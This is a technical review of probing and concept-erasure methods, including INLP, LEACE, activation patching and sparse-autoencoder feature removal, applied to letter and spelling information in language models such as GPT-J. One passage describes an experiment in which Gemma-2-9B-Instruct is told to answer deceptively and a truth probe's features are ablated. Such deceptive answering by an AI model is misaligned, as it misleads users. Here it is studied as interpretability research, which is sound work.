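The third column complicates this conclusion, because in seven rows at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM on Parity lost almost all its task accuracy while a new probe could still read the answer 86 percent of the time. By Jiang's own argument, such a drop shows that the network relies on the removed directions, but not that it needs the property. The two Mamba-2 rows are the best evidence for the reversal, because the probe did fall to chance there, and S3 on the transformer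 is close. An appendix also gives single-direction drops on Parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, which are outside the range of 0 to 4.9 percent, and Jiang doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figures are right, the reversal is smaller, though still substantial.

In one run of Mamba on Parity, INLP had to remove only 23 directions from the last layer. A new probe then scored 51.4 percent, but the network did the task as well as before, so it did not need the linear information that the probe had read. Only the output stage follows this layer, so parity presumably survived in some nonlinear form that the output stage could use.

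The Dyck results show why the random control is necessary. Those tests always removed 100 directions, most of the layer, and removing 100 random directions caused a drop of between 0.31 and 0.64. The comparison is more informative at 32 directions, where the transformer's drop was 0.83 for the probes' directions and 0.04 for random ones.

Features were harder to remove from larger models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pretrained models with 768-unit layers, and raised the limit on removed directions to 256, but new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, removal caused relative performance drops of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions, though new probes still scored 54 and 64 percent. Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete removal. That is reasonable if the damage comes from losing parity, but the random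 directions don't fully test this, because they matched the removed ones in number but not in how much of the activations' variation they carried.

### Erasure in one step

INLP removes so many directions partly because it chooses them poorly. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual training losses, if and only if all classes have the same average activation vector. For a yes-or-no property, an experimenter can make the two averages equal by removing one well-chosen direction.

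The method of the same name, short for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h-\bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. $P$ then picks out the part that correlates with the property, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For "contains K", the formula reduces to something simpler:

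$$r(h)_j = h_j - a_j\,(s - \bar s)$$

where $s$ is the weighted sum of a least-squares linear probe, $\bar s$ is its average, and $a_j$ is the response of unit $j$, which Haufe and colleagues' conversion gives. LEACE uses the probe's weights to measure how much K signal a word has, and then subtracts the pattern that this signal leaves on the units. Removing the probe's direction uses the weights for both steps, even though a weight is not a response.

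In the earlier two-unit example, unit 1 equals $k+m$ and unit 2 equals $m$. The probe's weights are 1 and −1, but only unit 1 responds to K.

| Word | Original | Probe's direction removed | Difference of averages removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| kit | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| mat | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| milk | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |

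After the probe's direction is removed, all four words still have different vectors, and a new linear probe can classify three of them correctly. LEACE erases K by making the vector for "kit" identical to that for "sit" and the vector for "milk" identical to that for "mat", but both units still respond to M. Removing the difference between the two averages also erases K, but unit 1 then stops responding to M. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this method, which takes less computation, protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE and removing the difference between the averages are equivalent if all units have zero mean and equal variance and are uncorrelated.

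The same step also removes the information about K in the $(y,y)$ example. If half the words contain a K, LEACE turns every vector into (0.5, 0.5). Jiang's objection therefore applies to removing the direction defined by a probe's weights, but not to every removal of a single direction.

The method used to remove a property can change which layers it seems to matter in. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for part of speech on BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, although a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11.

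A linear erasure has gaps that an experimenter should check:

- The two groups can have equal averages but different distributions, so a linear score may still rank K words above others more often than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points this out for AUROC.
- K may be erased from the list as a whole but still be decodable among words of one length. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same problem with gender, which a probe may recover within one profession.
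- Later layers can restore the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

To deal with this last problem, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the erasure at every layer. The experimenter fits an erasure to the first layer, passes the changed activations to the second, fits a new erasure there, and so on. Erasures fitted separately to the intact model might miss information that earlier erasures had moved.

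### Which part of the direction matters

Even when removing a probe's direction changes the output, only part of the direction may be responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in its activations. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer, "True" or "False", on 18.1 percent of statements.

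They then used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few active features out of many. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, its alignment with the probe is $|w\cdot d_i|$. They ranked the features in this way, and again by how sharply the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responds to a small change in $f_i$. The two rankings had little in common: of the top 200 features in each, only 22 were the same. The intervention subtracts a chosen set $S$ of features:

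$$h' = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i$$

Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score more than removing the features high in both rankings did, so a change in the score doesn't reliably predict a change in behavior.

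The shared features have an advantage partly because one of the rankings the researchers used to choose them already measures influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were closer together. Shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers, probe-only features 8.5 percent and random features 1.0 percent. But the ranking by influence does not explain the whole advantage, because 16 features chosen by that ranking alone changed only 5.4 percent of answers.

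A feature can also align closely with the probe but almost never be active. Another set of 16 features, chosen for both alignment and activation, changed 17.6 percent of answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 most aligned features.

In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True", but removing a feature that merely made the model more likely to say "True" would produce the same pattern. Similarly, if removing K features made a model answer "no" to every question about K, the experimenter should check whether it also answered "no" more often to questions about M.

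### Patching and dormant pathways

Instead of removing information, an experimenter can replace it. Activation patching runs the network on "kit" and saves an activation vector, then runs it on "sit" and substitutes the saved vector at the same layer and position. The usual score is the recovery

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{sit}}}{\ell_{\text{kit}} - \ell_{\text{sit}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the output score for the answer that is right for "kit". A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the answer.

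Jiang patched the next-to-last layer of Mamba-130M and recovered 97.5 percent of the gap on Parity, but deleting the probe's direction at either of the last two layers did no noticeable harm. These results are compatible because patching showed that the layer's whole vector was nearly sufficient to determine the answer, while deletion tested whether one direction was necessary. Patching the last layer recovered exactly 100 percent, but only because nothing after it could change the answer.

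A whole vector from "kit" carries everything the network has computed about the word, so a successful patch doesn't isolate the K. "Kit" and "sit" differ in meaning and frequency as well as in their first letters. To narrow the test, the experimenter can patch only along the probe's direction $\hat w$:

$$h' = h_{\text{sit}} + \big[(h_{\text{kit}} - h_{\text{sit}})\cdot \hat w\big]\,\hat w$$

This kind of patch can fail in the opposite way to the one Jiang found. Jiang reports that Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching part of the activation space can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a dormant pathway.

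An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that unit 1 is 1 for K words and 0 for others, but no later layer reads it. Unit 2 is 0 for every word, but it has a strong connection to the output for K. The K signal that the network really uses is somewhere else. An experimenter who patches along the diagonal, $\hat w = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, from "kit" at (1, 0) into "sit" at (0, 0) gets

$$h' = (0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1,1) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

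Unit 2 is now active for the first time, and the output shifts toward K. The direction tracks K perfectly and patching it works, yet the network never normally uses this route. Patching unit 1 alone would have no effect. Patching unit 2 alone would also have no effect, because its activation is the same for "kit" and "sit". Patching the parts of a successful direction separately can therefore expose the problem.

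Removing the same direction would also be misleading. It changes the activations for "kit" to (0.5, −0.5), and the negative activation of unit 2 pushes the output away from K. The refit check helps here, because a new probe can still read the K from unit 1.

### Activations outside their normal range

Unit 2 is an extreme case of a more general problem. The later layers of a network have learned to handle the activations that normally reach them, and an intervention can produce activations outside that range. Suppose that along some direction K words have an activation of 6 and all other words have 4. Projection sets both to 0. As with the removal of single units, zero may not be neutral. It is much further from the K words' activation than any real word's activation is, so the network may treat it as a very strong signal that there is no K. LEACE sets both to the average, which is 5 if the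 groups are equally large. No real word has an activation of 5 either, but it lies between the two real values.

Each step of repeated projection also shortens the whole vector, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that its length approaches zero if the steps continue. The harm a change does also depends on which part of the vector it affects, so a small change can be harmful and a larger one harmless. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9 percent of the activation vector's length and the shared features only 5.7 percent, but removing the shared features changed about twice as many answers.

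*LEACE* measured the wider damage by erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. The numbers below are the average bits each model needed to predict one byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method that ignores correlations between units. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
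|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Both methods erase part of speech, so the extra damage from SAL can't all come from that loss. The paper concludes that SAL alone would have overstated how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE may also overstate this for Pythia, which did worse after the erasure than a predictor with no access to context. Pythia had probably lost more than part-of-speech information, even though erasing random directions barely affected it.

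### The checks in order

Suppose an experimenter erases information about whether a word contains a K from one layer of a language model, then asks the model whether various words contain a K. Before interpreting any result, the experimenter needs to do the refit check, which involves training a new linear probe on the changed activations and testing it on words not used to fit the erasure, both overall and separately by word length. A small nonlinear probe and probes on later layers show whether the information remains in another form.

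If the new probes fail, the next check is to remove an equal number of random directions from the same layer, several times. The random directions should account for about as much of the activations' variation as the erased ones. Jiang did this for single directions by drawing 10,000 random candidates and keeping the 200 closest matches.

The last test is of behavior that shouldn't depend on K. Asking the model about M would show whether it has lost its ability to handle letters in general, and measuring how well it predicts ordinary text would reveal broader damage. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did, but a badly damaged model could pass that test.

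The following invented results show how the checks work together. Half of the words contain a K, so chance accuracy is 50 percent. The three middle columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| New probe for K | K questions | K questions, random removal | M questions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −30 | −1 | −1 | The model depends on the removed directions, but K is still there |
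| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No conclusion, because K is still there |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | The model can answer without a linear encoding of K at this layer |
| 50% | −30 | −28 | −29 | General damage |
| 50% | −30 | −1 | −28 | The removal affected something that all letters need |
| 50% | −30 | −1 | −1 | The model uses K, or something that goes with K in this word list |

A model that gives the result in the third row may still use K, because it may store the letter in a nonlinear form or read it again from another token's activations.

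The alternative in the last row remains because LEACE removes whatever separates the average K word from the average other word. If the K words are shorter, LEACE also removes some information about length, and if they all contain the K sound, it removes some information about sound. Matching the word lists before fitting the erasure reduces this risk.

Elazar and colleagues also tested directly whether removing a property had removed other information the model needed. After the removal, they gave the property's correct value back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech, so losing that property was enough to explain the damage. For grammatical dependencies, accuracy reached only 74 percent, compared with 94 percent before the removal, so the 738 directions removed must have carried other information that the model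 needed.

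## First-letter probes and interventions in GPT-J

*Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, a 2023 post by MW and JB on the forum LessWrong, covers most of this procedure, including decoding, removal and a check for wider damage. MW and JB trained linear probes on GPT-J's token embeddings, then changed the embeddings to see whether the model's answers changed too. GPT-J is now an old model, but the study is still a useful example because readers can learn as much from its gaps as from its results.

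GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. MW and JB kept the 46,893 tokens that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space.

### From "contains" to "begins with"

The first probes tested whether a token contains a given letter. These 26 linear probes, one per letter, had F1 scores close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's nonlinear probes. Testing whether GPT-J used this information required a question that it could answer with a single token, so that one embedding could be altered and the effect measured. When given a prompt with a few worked examples of yes-or-no questions about letters, GPT-J answered yes to nearly every question, and its accuracy was little better than guessing.

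GPT-J could often spell the same words letter by letter. MW and JB suspect that the yes-or-no question requires several steps, which a single output token doesn't allow. Whatever the reason, an intervention on this task would have been uninformative, because removing information can't lower a score much when it is already close to chance.

They therefore switched to first letters and trained 26 new probes, each to separate tokens that begin with one letter from all others. The new prompt contains two examples, "heaven" beginning with H and "same" beginning with S, followed by the test token, and ends just before that token's letter. GPT-J output the correct letter for about 96.7 percent of a sample of over 20,000 tokens.

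To predict a token's first letter from the 26 probes, MW and JB chose the letter whose probe direction made the smallest angle with the token's embedding. This method was right for 98.7 percent of all 46,893 tokens. The 546 tokens closest to the K direction all begin with K, and the set contains only 555 such tokens.

MW and JB consider the similar accuracies a reason to suspect that GPT-J uses the probe directions. This is weak evidence, since two methods can both be nearly perfect for different reasons. If GPT-J compared the same 26 angles, the two methods should mostly fail on the same tokens, but MW and JB report very little overlap between the methods' failures.

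### No held-out score

The 98.7 percent accuracy was measured on a set that includes the tokens the probes were trained on. In a footnote, MW and JB mention concerns about overfitting and explain that they scored the probes on the entire set. They report no accuracy for held-out tokens.

A probe with 4,096 weights can easily memorize which tokens begin with a rare letter. If the embeddings were random vectors of length 1, with no information about spelling, an experimenter could still make a probe for X by adding up the vectors of the 78 tokens that begin with X. Those tokens would score about 1 and all others about 0, each give or take 0.14. A cut-off near 0.6 would separate the two groups with almost no errors, but the probe would be useless on a new token. Common letters are much harder to memorize. S has 4,266 tokens, and the whole set has 11 tokens for every weight in a probe, so memorization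 probably can't explain most of the 98.7 percent.

Kaushal and Mahowald tested probes of the same embeddings on held-out words, keeping all forms of a word on the same side of their split. Their nonlinear probes, which looked for a letter anywhere in the token, found it 95.2 percent of the time when it came first and 94.5 percent when it came second. The dispute over their GPT-J average makes these figures less certain too. The figures support the claim that GPT-J's embeddings carry spelling information, but they don't show how accurate a linear first-letter probe would be. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) needed nonlinear probes on four later models because a linear classifier could not extract the letters.

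MW and JB argue that generalization doesn't matter here because they want to know whether GPT-J uses these directions. That is partly fair, since the vocabulary is fixed and GPT-J will never receive a new token. But a direction that partly reflects quirks of individual tokens is less likely to be one the model uses. Subtracting it from those tokens may also remove some of the information that identifies them, along with the letter.

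### Subtracting the first letter

For each token, MW and JB took the direction $\hat w$ of the probe for its first letter, scaled to length 1. They split off the part of the embedding that lies along this direction and subtracted $k$ times that part:

$$\text{emb}_{\text{par}} = (\text{emb}\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w, \qquad \text{emb}^{*} = \text{emb} - k\,\text{emb}_{\text{par}}$$

The new embedding's score along the direction is $(1-k)$ times the old one. At $k=1$ the score is zero, as in the projection described earlier. At $k=2$ it keeps its original size but changes sign, and larger values of $k$ push the embedding further away from the letter. The experimenters put the altered embedding into the prompt and asked for the first letter again.

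| k | GPT-J names the wrong letter | Nearest probe gives the wrong letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 97.5% |

The GPT-J figures for $k=1$ and $k=2$ come from samples of just over 1,000 tokens. At $k=1$ the model was still right 94.5 percent of the time, about two percentage points less than with intact embeddings.

The nearest-probe method failed at an average $k$ of 1.14, and changing GPT-J's answers typically took a push about four times as large. For a few tokens, no push in the test changed the answer. GPT-J still gave C as the first letter of "contact" at $k=29$, the largest value tested. MW and JB conclude that the angles to the probe directions are a major factor in how GPT-J finds first letters, but that it must also use something else.

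### Why 94.5 percent does not clear the direction

There are several reasons not to read the result at $k=1$ as evidence that GPT-J does not use the probe directions.

A score of zero can still be the highest of the 26. For most tokens, MW and JB found that the correct letter's probe was the only one with a positive score. Here is an invented token with three letters to choose from, assuming that their directions are at right angles:

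| k | Score for K | Score for M | Score for S | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 | K |
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | K |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 | M |

A model that picked the highest score would therefore still answer K after the projection. The nearest-probe method, which uses only these directions, was still right for 74.4 percent of tokens at $k=1$. Tokens that begin with other letters tend to score slightly below zero, so a score of zero isn't neutral.

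The rest of the embedding may also contain the first letter. MW and JB did not train new probes on the projected embeddings, and Jiang's refit check suggests they would probably have succeeded. Finally, GPT-J might identify the token from the 4,095 dimensions other than the probe direction and retrieve its first letter in a later layer, much as it can retrieve a word's meaning. The projection experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

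### Where the wrong answers go

GPT-J's first wrong letters were usually other letters in the token. MW and JB increased $k$ in steps for 1,052 tokens and recorded the first wrong letter that GPT-J gave for each. It was the token's second letter in 41.7 percent of cases, the third in 24.3 percent and the fourth in 10.7 percent. Only 13.7 percent were letters that don't occur in the token. For "hatred", the answer changed from H to A at $k=2$, and for "car" it changed to R at $k=17$.

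This pattern is probably the most interesting result of the subtraction experiments, because general damage might produce more letters from outside the word. It also fits MW and JB's observation that, in the intact embeddings, the probes for a token's later letters often rank high among the 26. The direction for "begins with A" may partly encode "contains an A", and would then dominate when the H is suppressed. A probe can easily learn this mixture, since most tokens in its contrast set contain no A.

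However, the nearest-probe method made different mistakes from GPT-J. At $k=2$, 44 percent of its wrong answers were letters that don't occur in the token, compared with 9 percent of GPT-J's. GPT-J therefore isn't just choosing the probe nearest to each embedding.

MW and JB don't report a control in which they push embeddings equally far in random directions and then ask GPT-J for the first letter. Without this control, we don't know how many of the 25.2 percent of errors at $k=2$ come from the letter direction and how many from moving the embedding at all. We also don't know whether GPT-J would name the second letter if the embedding were damaged in a more general way.

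*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how useful a random-direction control can be. It tested whether one direction in a language model was responsible for a kind of failure called a "derail". It fitted the direction on one half of the test items, then repeated the experiment with the halves swapped. In the two runs, 21 and 23 of 50 responses derailed without an intervention, 19 and 23 derailed after a random direction was removed, and 9 and 5 derailed after the fitted direction was removed. Removing the random direction still changed the wording of most responses, so it was not too weak to have any effect.

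### Do the words keep their meaning?

MW and JB checked whether their pushes had ruined the embeddings. They asked GPT-J to complete the phrase "A typical definition of" for 189 whole English words at increasing values of $k$. In almost all cases, the definition remained intact well beyond the value of $k$ at which the first letter changed. GPT-J still defined "hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility at $k=10$, gave a circular definition at $k=20$, and by $k=40$ defined it as "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

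At $k=2$, GPT-J defined "hatred" correctly but gave A as its first letter. This counts against the idea that GPT-J finds the first letter only by recognizing the word and recalling its spelling. If it did, it should still have answered H.

The test has two weaknesses. MW and JB included only the cleanest cases, words for which GPT-J's first wrong answer was the second letter. A definition may also be harder to disrupt than a first letter, in which case a small push in any direction could change the letter without changing the definition.

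They used random directions here only to study the loss of meaning. Far enough along any direction, GPT-J gave the same odd definitions, involving members of groups or small round objects. In the follow-up *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) investigates these definitions and links them to an embedding's distance from the average of all the embeddings, but explicitly leaves the first-letter question aside.

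### Adding a different letter

In the last experiment, MW and JB added a letter instead of removing one. They took 100 random tokens and three random letters for each, and added a small multiple of the new letter's probe vector:

$$\text{emb}^{*} = \text{emb} + c\,w_{\text{new}}$$

With $c = 0.005$, GPT-J output the new letter in about 94 percent of the 300 trials and the original letter in the other 18. Of those 18 failures, 16 involved Q, X, Y or Z, which have the shortest probe vectors. Scaling all 26 vectors to the same length raised the success rate to 98 percent.

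This is much better evidence than the subtraction results because the experimenters chose the letter in advance, and a random intervention would produce that letter only about 4 percent of the time. Later layers must therefore respond in a letter-specific way to these directions or to something that overlaps with them.

The size of the added vector matters, however:

| Length of the added vector | New letter named | Definitions |
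|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost never | mostly intact |
| 0.61 | usually | some damage |
| 1.21 | almost always | widespread damage |

Most embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the average embedding. If the added vector is roughly at right angles to a token's displacement from that average, a token at distance 1 moves to

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.61^2} \approx 1.17,$$

which is outside the usual range but below the maximum of 1.31 for real tokens. A vector of length 1.21 moves it to about 1.57, well beyond any real token.

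It would be more important to compare the added vectors' lengths with how far real K tokens lie along the K direction, which MW and JB don't report. The results for "hatred" allow a rough guess. GPT-J could still define the word after a push of ten times the word's own component along the H direction, while an added vector of length 1.21 usually ruined definitions. If the two kinds of push do similar damage, the word's own component is below about 0.12, and the successful vectors were at least five times as long. If so, the experiment shows that GPT-J responds to an exaggerated letter signal, but not that it relies on the normal one. As with the dormant pathway, an unusually strong input may activate a route that ordinary tokens don't use.

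Part of the difficulty is that the original letter was still present and competed with the new one. A fairer test would replace an H token's H and K scores with the average scores of real K tokens, then check whether GPT-J answers K. This exchanges one letter for the other while keeping both scores within their normal range.

### The measurement that would decide

The exchange would test whether a normal-sized signal is enough to change the answer. To test whether GPT-J needs the linear letter information, one must erase all of it, for all 26 letters together. LEACE can do this by removing at most 25 of the 4,096 dimensions, because the averages of 26 groups differ along at most 25 directions. Removing the same number of random directions should do little harm by itself. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing as many random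 directions as LEACE needed barely changed a model's performance.

The experimenter would fit the erasure on part of the vocabulary, then run both the refit check and the first-letter prompt on the rest.

If the new probe fails but GPT-J still names the first letter about 96 percent of the time, GPT-J doesn't need the linear information that the probes use. If GPT-J's accuracy drops sharply, while random removals have little effect and it can still define words, then it depends on that information or on something closely tied to it, such as the word's first sound. The experimenter can test for the effect of sound with tokens like "knife" and "phone", whose first sound doesn't match their first letter.

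## Letter information that language models store, assemble or fail to use

GPT-J's output is almost always correct when the prompt asks for a word's first letter. But it answered yes to nearly every question about whether a word contains a given letter, even though probes can detect a word's letters in the model's embeddings. To explain gaps like this, researchers have looked for letter information in the token embedding, at the word's tokens in later layers, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

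### Letters in the embedding

Itzhak and Levy's spelling probe generates a token's spelling one letter at a time from the token's embedding and the letters generated so far. It spelled 32.9 percent of held-out tokens exactly for GPT-2 Medium and 40.9 percent for AraBERT, an Arabic model. Under the strictest filter, which removes similar and related tokens from the training set, these scores fell to 16.5 and 19.5 percent.

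The probe probably does not limit these scores. Itzhak and Levy also trained a set of embeddings purely for spelling, and a newly trained probe spelled 93.5 percent of held-out tokens from those. The scores do depend heavily on the filter. On whole words without any filter, RoBERTa-Base scored 43.0 percent and CharacterBERT, which builds its word vectors from letters, scored 28.2 percent. With the strictest filter, CharacterBERT scored higher, at 12.9 percent compared with 9.9 percent for RoBERTa-Base.

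Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. GPT-J had the highest average F1 score, followed by RoBERTa at 86.4 and GPT-2 at 84.3. The two versions of BERT scored 77 and 79, and GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word, scored 68. Random embeddings scored about 50. These averages are disputed, but Sato and Sasano's lower scores for GPT-J, GPT-2 and BERT rank the three models in the same order. The result also holds for other scripts. A multilingual model scored 81 for Cyrillic, 79 for Devanagari and 76 for Arabic.

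### Letter presence and letter position

Hiraoka and Inui reached a more negative conclusion from four later models. They took tokens of at least five letters and trained a separate nonlinear probe for each of the first five positions. The probes predicted the first letter from the embeddings of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with over 80 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell steadily at later positions. Accuracy for Amber-6.7B was much lower even on the first letter. Yet the models could spell many of these tokens when given three examples. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4 percent of them without error, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9 percent.

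This is compatible with Kaushal and Mahowald's results for GPT-J, where the chance of finding a letter dropped by only about one percentage point per position, because "contains N" and "has N in fourth place" are different properties. Suppose an embedding encodes which six letters "planet" contains but not their order. A presence probe would be right about all 26 letters, while a position probe, guessing among the six, would be right 17 percent of the time.

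Itzhak and Levy's probe does need the order, but it gets help from the letters it has already written. The chance of spelling a whole token is a product:

$$P(\text{whole token}) = \prod_{n} P(\text{letter } n \text{ right} \mid \text{earlier letters right})$$

An accuracy of 85 percent per letter gives a 32 percent chance (0.85⁷) of spelling a seven-letter token correctly. Later letters are often easy to predict from earlier ones. For example, English spelling alone suggests an E after "languag". But Hiraoka and Inui's probe has to predict the fifth letter without being given the first four.

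The type of probe explains less. Hiraoka and Inui give no score for the linear probe that failed on their embeddings, and linear probes have worked well on embeddings from other models, including GPT-J. The failure may therefore be due more to how they fitted the probe than to how the embeddings encode letters.

To find where the later letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui probed each layer while the model was spelling. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, they ended the prompt with "t o" and read the activations at the O. The probe's accuracy was moderate in the early layers and dipped in the middle. It then jumped about 45 percent of the way through LLaMA3-8B and was nearly perfect by the end. They conclude that the upper layers reconstruct spelling that the embedding lacks.

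However, the comparison is uneven because the embedding probe receives only the token, while the layer probe also has access to the letters spelled so far. The last layers must also encode the next letter in some form, because the model is about to output it. A fairer baseline would give the embedding probe the earlier letters.

Hiraoka and Inui's measurements of attention, the mechanism that copies information from one token's position to another, suggest a different explanation. In three of the four models, attention to the original token peaked in the layer where accuracy jumped. If the model copies the later letters from the original token in that layer, some form of them must already be present at that token's position. Hiraoka and Inui probed that position only at the embedding.

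### Stored with the word or produced by the question

Acharya and colleagues did probe the later layers at that position. They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same kind of linear probe in two places. The first was the word's own tokens in the sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' These activations can't depend on a question, because none precedes the word. The second was the end of the prompt, which was either that neutral sentence or a question such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'.

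The table gives the average accuracy, in percentage points above the nuisance floor, for prompts without worked examples. The third column gives the share of the word-level signal already in the token embedding.

| Property | Word's own tokens | Share in embedding | End of neutral sentence | End of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 50.8 | about 55% | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 31.4 | 73% | 11.5 | 35.6 |
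| Most frequent letter | 16.5 | 82% | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 0.3 | none to divide | 2.9 | 19.3 |

All 16 models encoded the three letter properties at the word itself, and the embedding already contained about 70 percent of that signal on average. The result for last letters qualifies Hiraoka and Inui's conclusion that embeddings encode little beyond the first letter. They counted positions only from the start of a token, but endings such as "-s" and "-ed" carry grammatical information that is useful for a model to encode. Some of the last-letter signal may come from tokens that training and test words share.

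For word length, by contrast, the probe barely beat the floor at the word itself but clearly beat it at the end of the question. Models therefore seem to assemble word length when a prompt requires it.

The word-level signal did not grow reliably with model size. For last letters the correlation with size was 0.47, which is not significant with 16 models but doesn't rule out growth either. The effect of asking the question did grow. If $N$ is the number of parameters, the fitted line is

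$$A_{\text{question}} - A_{\text{neutral}} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N$$

where both accuracies come from the end of the prompt. The slope $\beta$ was 12.6 points per tenfold increase in size for the last letter, 19.2 for the most frequent letter and 14.0 for the letter at a given position. It was 9.4 for the letter just before a given one, although the probe cleared the floor on that task in only three models.

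This growth occurs only in the later layers. When Acharya and colleagues used only the second half of each network, the four slopes were between 9.1 and 20.2 points. When they used only the first quarter, no slope was larger than 1.5. The early layers contain a signal at the end of the question, but it is about equally strong in small and large models. It may come from copying the word's spelling to the next few tokens.

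In large models, more letter information can be read at the end of the question than at the word. For last letters, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 25.7 points above the floor at the end of the question and 30.7 at the word. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 43.4 at the end of the question and 34.4 at the word. Acharya and colleagues suggest this may happen because the model computes something new, combines information from several tokens of the word, or converts existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

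The signal may also partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probe beat the models' own last-letter answers by 42.4 points in the three smallest models but by only 1.3 in the three largest. The large models were about to output the right letter, so their late layers had to encode it. The upcoming answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the late signal also appears without examples, when large models often continue the sentence instead of answering.

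Acharya and colleagues tested this idea at the final layer. They trained a new probe on only the directions from which the model computes its scores for the possible answers. It was 12 points more accurate than a probe on random directions, but only 1.7 points more accurate than one on the directions along which the activations vary most, which are chosen without reference to the answers.

The signal depends on which question the prompt asks. Acharya and colleagues probed for a word's last letter while the prompt asked for something else about the word, such as its length. They attribute 70 percent of the question's effect to asking for the last letter, 8 percent to asking any question about the word's letters, and 22 percent to ending the prompt where an answer should follow. For the most frequent letter, the shares were 40, 38 and 22 percent.

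The same study also tested whether a question placed before the word changes how the model encodes the word. In the first experiment, last letters were easier to decode at the word when the question came first, in all 16 models and by 6.2 points on average. In a follow-up with better-matched prompts, the advantage shrank to 2.1 points and appeared in only 11 models. Adding "In" to the start of the neutral sentence had a larger effect than that.

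None of these experiments changes the activations, so they don't show that a model uses the information stored with the word when it answers.

### Does a model know the count?

Datta and colleagues tested letter counting in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answer was one, two or three equally often, and most models were right about 33 percent of the time, which is chance. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while LLaMA chose among the three numbers almost at random. Instruction-tuned versions scored around 40 percent.

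Linear probes for the count did much better. The accuracies below are for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over separate probes for each letter.

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single token, early layers | above 90% |
| The last token of the word | above 80% |
| The end of the prompt | below 80% |

For the other models too, accuracy at the word's last token was above 80 percent in most layers, including the middle ones. The correct count was decodable even when the model answered wrongly. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct count internally but fail to express it.

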